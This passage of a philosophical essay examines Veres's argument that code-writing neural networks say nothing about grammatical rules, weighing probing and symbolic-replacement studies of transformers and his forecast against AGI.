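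This is the general principle behind Veres's argument. The clock example establishes it as well as Python does, although Python adds a case in which the imitators are the neural networks in dispute. Kodner and colleagues also give positive reasons to think that people and language models work differently. A child hears at most about ten million words a year, while GPT-3 trained on 300 billion words and word fragments, which would take roughly 30,000 years to hear at that rate.

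That gap is the best defence against the second calculation above. The success of a system without rules that needs 30,000 years of language is weak evidence about whether a child without rules could learn from a few years' worth. Someone who accepts this defence might raise the 0.1 only to 0.3, which would leave the probability of rules at 0.75.

Piantadosi answers that models learn most syntax from just 10 to 100 million words and spend the rest of their training mainly on other things, such as facts about the world. Kodner and colleagues doubt the test behind that finding. In two-thirds of its sentences on subject-verb agreement, the subject and verb are next to each other. In the rest, the verb always agrees with the first noun. A model could therefore get every item right by matching the verb to the first noun, without understanding the sentence's structure.

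The linguist Roni Katzir, who also replied to Piantadosi, based his argument on models' errors. In English one can say "the book that Ann wrote and that Bill reviewed", but not "the book that Ann wrote and that Bill reviewed the film". If one of the joined clauses has a gap (here, a missing object), the other must have one too. Given a longer sentence of this kind, ChatGPT preferred the ungrammatical version. When the subject was a single duck, it also chose the common verb "are" over "destroys", which was unlikely but grammatical. Katzir took these errors to show that such models cannot tell what is grammatical from what is probable.

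These mistakes date from 2023, and later models may not make them. Katzir anticipated this and based the argument on a comparison of what children and models learn from similar amounts of language, which better scores do not settle. Katzir does not use code, and argues that language models are unlike people, whereas Veres argues that even a perfect imitation would leave the question of rules open.

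### Good models that leave the mechanism open

Some philosophers accept that language models may not reveal how speakers' minds work, yet still find them useful for studying language. In *Are AI language models scientific models of language?*, Ladyman and Nefdt (2026) point out that models in other sciences often predict well without showing a mechanism. Astronomers who put the Earth at the centre of the universe had the wrong arrangement, but their models captured real regularities in how the planets appear to move and predicted their positions to several significant figures. Kodner and colleagues use the same example to warn that accurate predictions can come from a false theory. Both points are correct, because capturing regularities and explaining what produces them are different aims for a model.

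Grindrod (2024), in *Modelling Language using Large Language Models*, proposes that language models represent a public language, the set of conventions that a community shares, and not the minds of its speakers. The models train on text from a great many people, and conventions belong to groups of people. Grindrod hopes that researchers can go beyond predicting text by matching parts of a network to particular conventions, such as the grammatical relations between words, and so learn why people write as they do.

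This proposal suits Python well. A network trained on code could be a good model of how programmers use the language, including habits that the specification leaves out, without working like a parser. It would not compete with the specification. Onea, Kobayashi and Wurmbrand (2025) take a similar view of English, holding that language models and generative grammar are different models that coexist. Veres could accept this as long as nobody used the network to deny the grammar. But the network's performance would then be informative about language, which his word "irrelevant" rules out.

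Neither Ladyman and Nefdt nor Grindrod answers the argument from code. Ladyman and Nefdt mention it but set it aside, describing it as an argument about the code from which networks are built, whereas Veres's argument is about the code that networks write. Grindrod takes up only Veres's proposal to call the systems "corpus models", and objects that developers test them on text held back from training so that they learn more than their corpus. Even if that objection succeeds, it leaves open whether a network that generalises well beyond its training text does so by rules.

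## What code-writing networks do internally, and what they can do

Veres doubts that networks generalise by rules, and his reason is how they represent words. In a classical system, a symbol makes the same contribution to every expression that contains it. Veres cites a proof by Yun and colleagues that a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, can approximate almost any continuous function from one sequence of vectors to another. The proof relies on giving each word a vector that depends on the whole sentence, so "I" has one vector in "I am happy" and another in "I am Bob". Veres concludes that such a system cannot be building the whole from its parts.

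This is weak evidence. The proof concerns what a transformer could compute with suitable connection strengths, and training may produce something else. A word's vector can also vary with the sentence in an orderly way. A parser that marks "I" as the subject of "am" records something about the sentence alongside the word, but is still a symbolic system. Whether the vectors act as symbols depends on whether one can separate the word's contribution from that of its position.

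Other researchers had already found signs of grammar inside language models. Hewitt and Manning used a probe, a simple formula fitted to read a property off a network's vectors, and found that the vectors implicitly contain syntax trees. After a suitable transformation, a verb lies closer to its subject than to irrelevant nouns in between. In "the keys to the cabinet are", for example, "are" would lie closer to "keys" than to "cabinet".

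Veres accepts this finding but denies that it shows the network has learned rules. He borrows the philosopher Ryan Nefdt's distinction between a system that computes by combining meaningful parts and one that merely produces results that someone else can divide into meaningful parts. For example, a person can analyse "bachelor" as "unmarried" plus "man" without having learned the word that way. Likewise, the trees that a probe finds might not affect what the network does next.

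That is a fair objection to probes, but it doesn't show that rules are absent. Veres writes that a programming language's grammar is "by hypothesis, not learned" by the model. He reasons from parsimony that networks probably handle code and natural language the same way, and he has already argued that they don't learn a grammar of natural language.

### Networks trained on artificial grammars

Artificial languages make it easier to test whether a network has learned a grammar, because the researchers know every rule and every parse tree. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, wrote phrase structure grammars that generate strings of up to 729 symbols from an alphabet as small as three. They trained GPT-2-style networks on the strings alone, then used probes to predict which larger phrases each symbol belonged to. On the hardest of their main grammars, the probes were right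 93% to 100% of the time, depending on the level of the tree, for a trained network with a modern way of encoding positions, compared with 45% to 71% for an untrained network.

A standard way to parse such strings is dynamic programming, which solves small problems first and reuses the answers. Let D(i, j, A) mean that words i + 1 to j can form a phrase of type A. With Chomsky's six rules, the last steps for "the man hit the ball" are:

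```
D(3,4,T)    and D(4,5,N)   give D(3,5,NP)         the ball
D(2,3,Verb) and D(3,5,NP)  give D(2,5,VP)         hit the ball
D(0,2,NP)   and D(2,5,VP)  give D(0,5,Sentence)   the man hit the ball
```

To carry out the last step, a network at word 5 has to look up what it stored at word 2, where the previous phrase ended. Allen-Zhu and Li found this pattern in their networks, which stored information about a phrase near its final symbol. Attention, the mechanism by which a transformer draws on earlier positions, tended to link the end of one phrase to the end of the phrase next to it. But they could not identify the exact algorithm, because the same calculation can be done in exponentially many orders. *An expressivity analysis of hierarchical modelling in deep transformers via bounded-depth grammars* (2026) mathematically constructs a transformer that performs these steps, which proves that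 the architecture can carry them out.

Parley (2026), in *Stagewise and Interpretable Emergence of Inside—Outside Computation in Transformer-based Language Models*, tracked how small transformers learned to predict the last symbol of a string whose parse tree could take any of 1,872 shapes. Their performance was measured by loss, the average of minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct symbol. Parley could calculate the loss for a predictor that used only part of the grammar. Suppose a predictor uses only the two symbols before the last one. If it also has the information that the final group has three members, about two of the eight possible symbols remain, and the loss is about ln 2, or 0.69. If it has no information about whether the group has two members or three, the loss rises to about ln 2 + ¾ ln 2, or 1.21.

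The networks' loss levelled off near 1.21, then near 0.69, and then at lower values that require deeper rules. Each drop came as probes began to detect another hidden symbol of the parse tree. By the end of training, probes could read the most abstract symbols from the middle layers onwards, and the later layers refined the prediction. This resembles the textbook method for such grammars, which works up from words to phrases and then back down to use the context. Parley tested the networks on a tree shape that made up only about one in 8,000 of the training strings, so they had learned much more than common sequences.

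The evidence from real code is weaker. *What, Where, and How* (2026) reports that probes on a Qwen code model identified 24 kinds of syntax-tree element with 97.6% to 99.7% accuracy in all 28 layers. But each of these elements comes with a keyword, such as "while" in a `while` loop, so a probe could succeed by detecting the keyword. The high accuracy in the earliest layers suggests that it may. *Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs* (2025) reports that syntax-tree predictions in two code models were accurate in the early layers, became less accurate in the middle layers, and recovered in the higher ones. The middle layers largely ignored changes to variable names. *Failure by Interference* (2025) reports that language models still made mistakes with brackets, and attributes these to faulty mechanisms that overshadow sound ones. This is hard to reconcile with a single exact parser inside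 the network.

### Replacing a network's vectors with symbols

A probe can find structure in a network without showing that the network uses it. In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) therefore replaced networks' internal vectors with symbolic structures and checked whether the networks still worked.

Their starting point is that a network cannot represent a sentence just by adding up the vectors for its words, because "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" would then look the same. A tensor product representation, which Paul Smolensky, one of the paper's authors, introduced in 1987, solves this by pairing each item with its position. In a toy version, the letters A, B and C are the numbers 1, 2 and 3, the first position is [1, 0] and the second is [0, 1]. Multiplying each letter by its position and adding the results gives:

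CA = 3 × [1, 0] + 1 × [0, 1] = [3, 1]

AC = 1 × [1, 0] + 3 × [0, 1] = [1, 3]

In the full version the items are vectors too:

E = W(Σ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b

Here fᵢ is an item, rᵢ is its position, and ⊗ multiplies every number in one by every number in the other. W and b stretch, rotate and shift the sum, so the final list of numbers can look meaningless even though the pairing of items with positions is intact.

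McCoy and colleagues first chose a scheme of positions, then adjusted f, r, W and b to bring E as close as possible to the network's own vectors. Finally, they replaced those vectors with E. The formula is restrictive enough that some schemes fit poorly. In small networks trained to reverse lists of letters, counting positions from the left gave a poor match, but when positions were counted from both ends, accuracy stayed at 99.98% or higher in all ten networks.

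The researchers also studied seven language models: Gemma 3, GPT-2, GPT-OSS, Pythia, Qwen3, OLMo 2 and Llama 3.1. In each, they took the vector for the full stop after a sentence or list and trained a separate decoder to reconstruct the preceding words from it. For simple sentences such as "The spy helped the poet", the decoder worked perfectly with the symbolic approximation. The vectors for complex sentences also had symbolic structure, but mainly that of a list. Word order fitted them much better than syntax, even when the researchers trained the decoder to write out a parse tree.

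With GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, they replaced the vectors for every part of the input that varied between problems, in all 25 layers, and let the model itself produce the answer. One of its six tasks was to predict what a short Python function returns. A typical problem was:

```
def change(sequence):
    return ["Q"] + sequence

def alter(sequence):
    return sequence[::-1]

y = ["S", "M", "V"]
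x = ["U", "C"]

change(y)
```

The answer is `["Q", "S", "M", "V"]`. In other problems, the functions sorted a list, repeated it, or added a letter at the end. GPT-OSS solved more than 96% of the problems with its own vectors. With the best approximation, which used positions such as "second letter in the list x", accuracy fell by at most 2.36 percentage points on any of the six tasks. That largest drop was in arithmetic, so the model still solved more than 93% of the code problems.

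McCoy and colleagues also edited single parts of the network's representation of a program. They subtracted the vector for one letter in its position and added the vector for another, and in 99 of 100 trials the model answered as if the program had contained the new letter. Changing which function the program called worked in 95 trials, and changing which list it used worked in 96. This largely answers Veres's objection to probes, because it shows that the parts cause the output. It does not show what operations the network performs on them. McCoy and colleagues compare themselves to a biologist who describes a finished feather without studying how feathers grow.

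The code task is also a weak test of grammar, because all the programs are legal and follow one template. The model has to handle lists and track which name stands for which value, but it never has to parse nested statements or reject an illegal program. The English tasks come closer to testing syntax. When GPT-OSS had to turn active sentences into passive ones, positions based on sentence structure fitted slightly better than positions based on word order. An edit designed to move an adjective between two grammatical positions also worked much better on sentences with the matching structure than on those where only the word order matched.

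Veres's prediction that networks would fail on unfamiliar combinations also has some support. In an experiment by Kim and Linzen, networks trained on sentences with "hedgehog" only as a subject often made errors when it was an object. McCoy and colleagues, who cite the experiment, suggest that networks may form orderly representations only for combinations that appeared in their training data.

### Does an approximate match count?

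In an online discussion in 2022, Veres said that a network that implements Python's grammar would have operations isomorphic to the production rules in Python's BNF specification. Each rule would correspond to one operation, and the operations would combine as the rules do. Veres said we learn nothing about Python's grammar from a network that writes Python without such operations.

None of these experiments meets that standard for Python. The networks trained on artificial grammars come closest, but nobody has matched their operations to individual rules.

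Taken literally, however, the standard would also exclude some ordinary parsers. A grammar does not fix the order in which a parser applies its rules, and many parsers first split rules with three parts into rules with two. These parsers accept exactly the same strings, but their operations no longer match the original rules one to one. A fairer standard would require a network to apply some exact set of rules equivalent to the grammar. The experiments on artificial grammars give some reason to think that networks can learn to do this approximately.

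McCoy and colleagues think approximation is the normal case. They defend limitivism, Smolensky's view that networks approach symbol systems in the limit but realise them only imperfectly. Across 31 kinds of edit to GPT-OSS, the average success rate was 90.3%, which is high, but lower than an exact symbol system would achieve. More surprisingly, the decoder reconstructed 71% of the complex sentences from the vectors in GPT-OSS's middle layer but 96% from the symbolic approximation, although the researchers had trained it only on the real vectors. They infer that the decoder had learned to rely on a symbolic structure that the real vectors contain in a noisy form.

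A network like this fits neither side of Veres's dilemma, in which a network either implements the grammar or mimics it without rules. Its success still gives no reason to deny that rules exist, since it may succeed because it approximates them. But its departures from the rules should be judged differently in Python and English. The specification settles what is legal Python, so a network that departs from it is wrong. English has no such authority, so a network that treats "It quaked her bowels" as slightly odd, where a grammar must either allow or forbid it, might describe speakers better than the grammar does.

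An approximately symbolic network could therefore compete with existing grammars of English, though never with the grammar of Python. Fluent output alone would not show that it was the better theory of English. Researchers would also need to compare its departures from the rules with those of speakers.

GPT-OSS used the same kind of pairing for code and English, with different positions for each task. This gives some support to Veres's guess that one mechanism serves both, but makes it harder to describe that mechanism as non-symbolic.

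### From grammar to a forecast

In several posts in 2022, Veres extended the argument to the future of AI. He was responding to the Future Fund, a philanthropic fund that had put the chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI) at 20% by 2043 and 60% by 2100. The fund had in mind systems that could run entire companies without people. Veres thought both probabilities should be close to zero.

In *My argument against AGI*, Veres says that early AI relied on classical symbolic systems and failed to reach general intelligence. People expected neural networks to do better because their success seemed to show that they were a better model of the mind. Veres holds that the argument from code removes that reason. Many experts want to add a new, non-classical kind of symbolic system to networks, but he replies that the success of networks gives no grounds for preferring the new kind to the old.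 In his view, only "faith and marketing" support the expectation of AGI.

Losing one reason to expect success is not a reason to expect failure. An AI system could run a company without thinking as people do. The example of code is even some evidence for success, since a network that writes code does the work of a symbolic system, whatever its internal method.

To put the chance of AGI by 2043 close to zero, Veres needs to be nearly certain of three further claims, none of which the reductio supports: that general intelligence requires classical rules, that networks can't learn to carry them out, and that nobody will combine networks with a working symbolic system by 2043. Suppose, for illustration, that the claims are independent and each has a probability of 0.9. All three then hold with a probability of 0.73, and if the Future Fund's 20% applies in the remaining cases, the chance of AGI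 by 2043 is about 5%.

Veres's main additional premise is that networks can imitate a symbolic system where it has produced many examples, as with language and Python, but struggle with tasks such as planning, where examples are lacking. The `:=` construction illustrates the idea. Veres allowed that a network might pick it up from a few examples. But some of those examples might come from students who had written this by mistake:

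```
if (n = len(a)) > 10:
```

A network with only the examples cannot determine which version is right, whereas a programmer can check the grammar. Veres thought only classical systems could generalise from few or no examples without breaking the rules.

The comparison is unequal because only the programmer has the grammar. Without it, the programmer would also have to guess. A language model can be given the grammar in its prompt, and *RELIC* (2025) tests models this way, asking whether a supplied grammar generates a given string. *Diagnosing CFG Interpretation in LLMs* (2026) tests how sensitive models are to a grammar's formatting by using keywords, C-style braces and semicolons, or Lisp-style nested parentheses. The task is not easy for people even with the grammar. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that a person who had the rules of one of their artificial languages might need scratch paper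 and half an hour to check one string.

Some of the failures that Veres cited were soon out of date. He said he had found no language model that could reliably tell what "it" refers to in "The dog chased the cat but it got away" and "The dog chased the cat but it tripped and fell". A reader tried each sentence five times on GPT-3, which was right every time. Veres conceded that pointing to failures was not a strong argument and said his main argument relied on what the models could do, although his forecast depends on what they cannot do.

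Veres also reported that LeCun had agreed that the networks of 2022 could not write long, complex Python programs, because these require planning. By late 2026, the strongest models could write such programs, and they often finished day-long software tasks.

Mathematics is a harder test, because a new problem has no published solution to copy. In 2024, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof solved three of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. It wrote its proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. By late 2026, AI systems had also solved problems that mathematicians had not solved, some with machine-checked proofs.

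A defender of Veres could reply that training data contain many other proofs. But if those count as examples, most kinds of planning have examples too, and the premise no longer predicts where networks will fail. The defender could also give some of the credit to Lean, a classical symbolic system, but the forecast would still fail because Veres extended it to networks combined with classical systems.

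The forecast could still come true, because the Future Fund had in mind abilities like running a company, and a system that finishes long software tasks and proves theorems may still be unable to do that.
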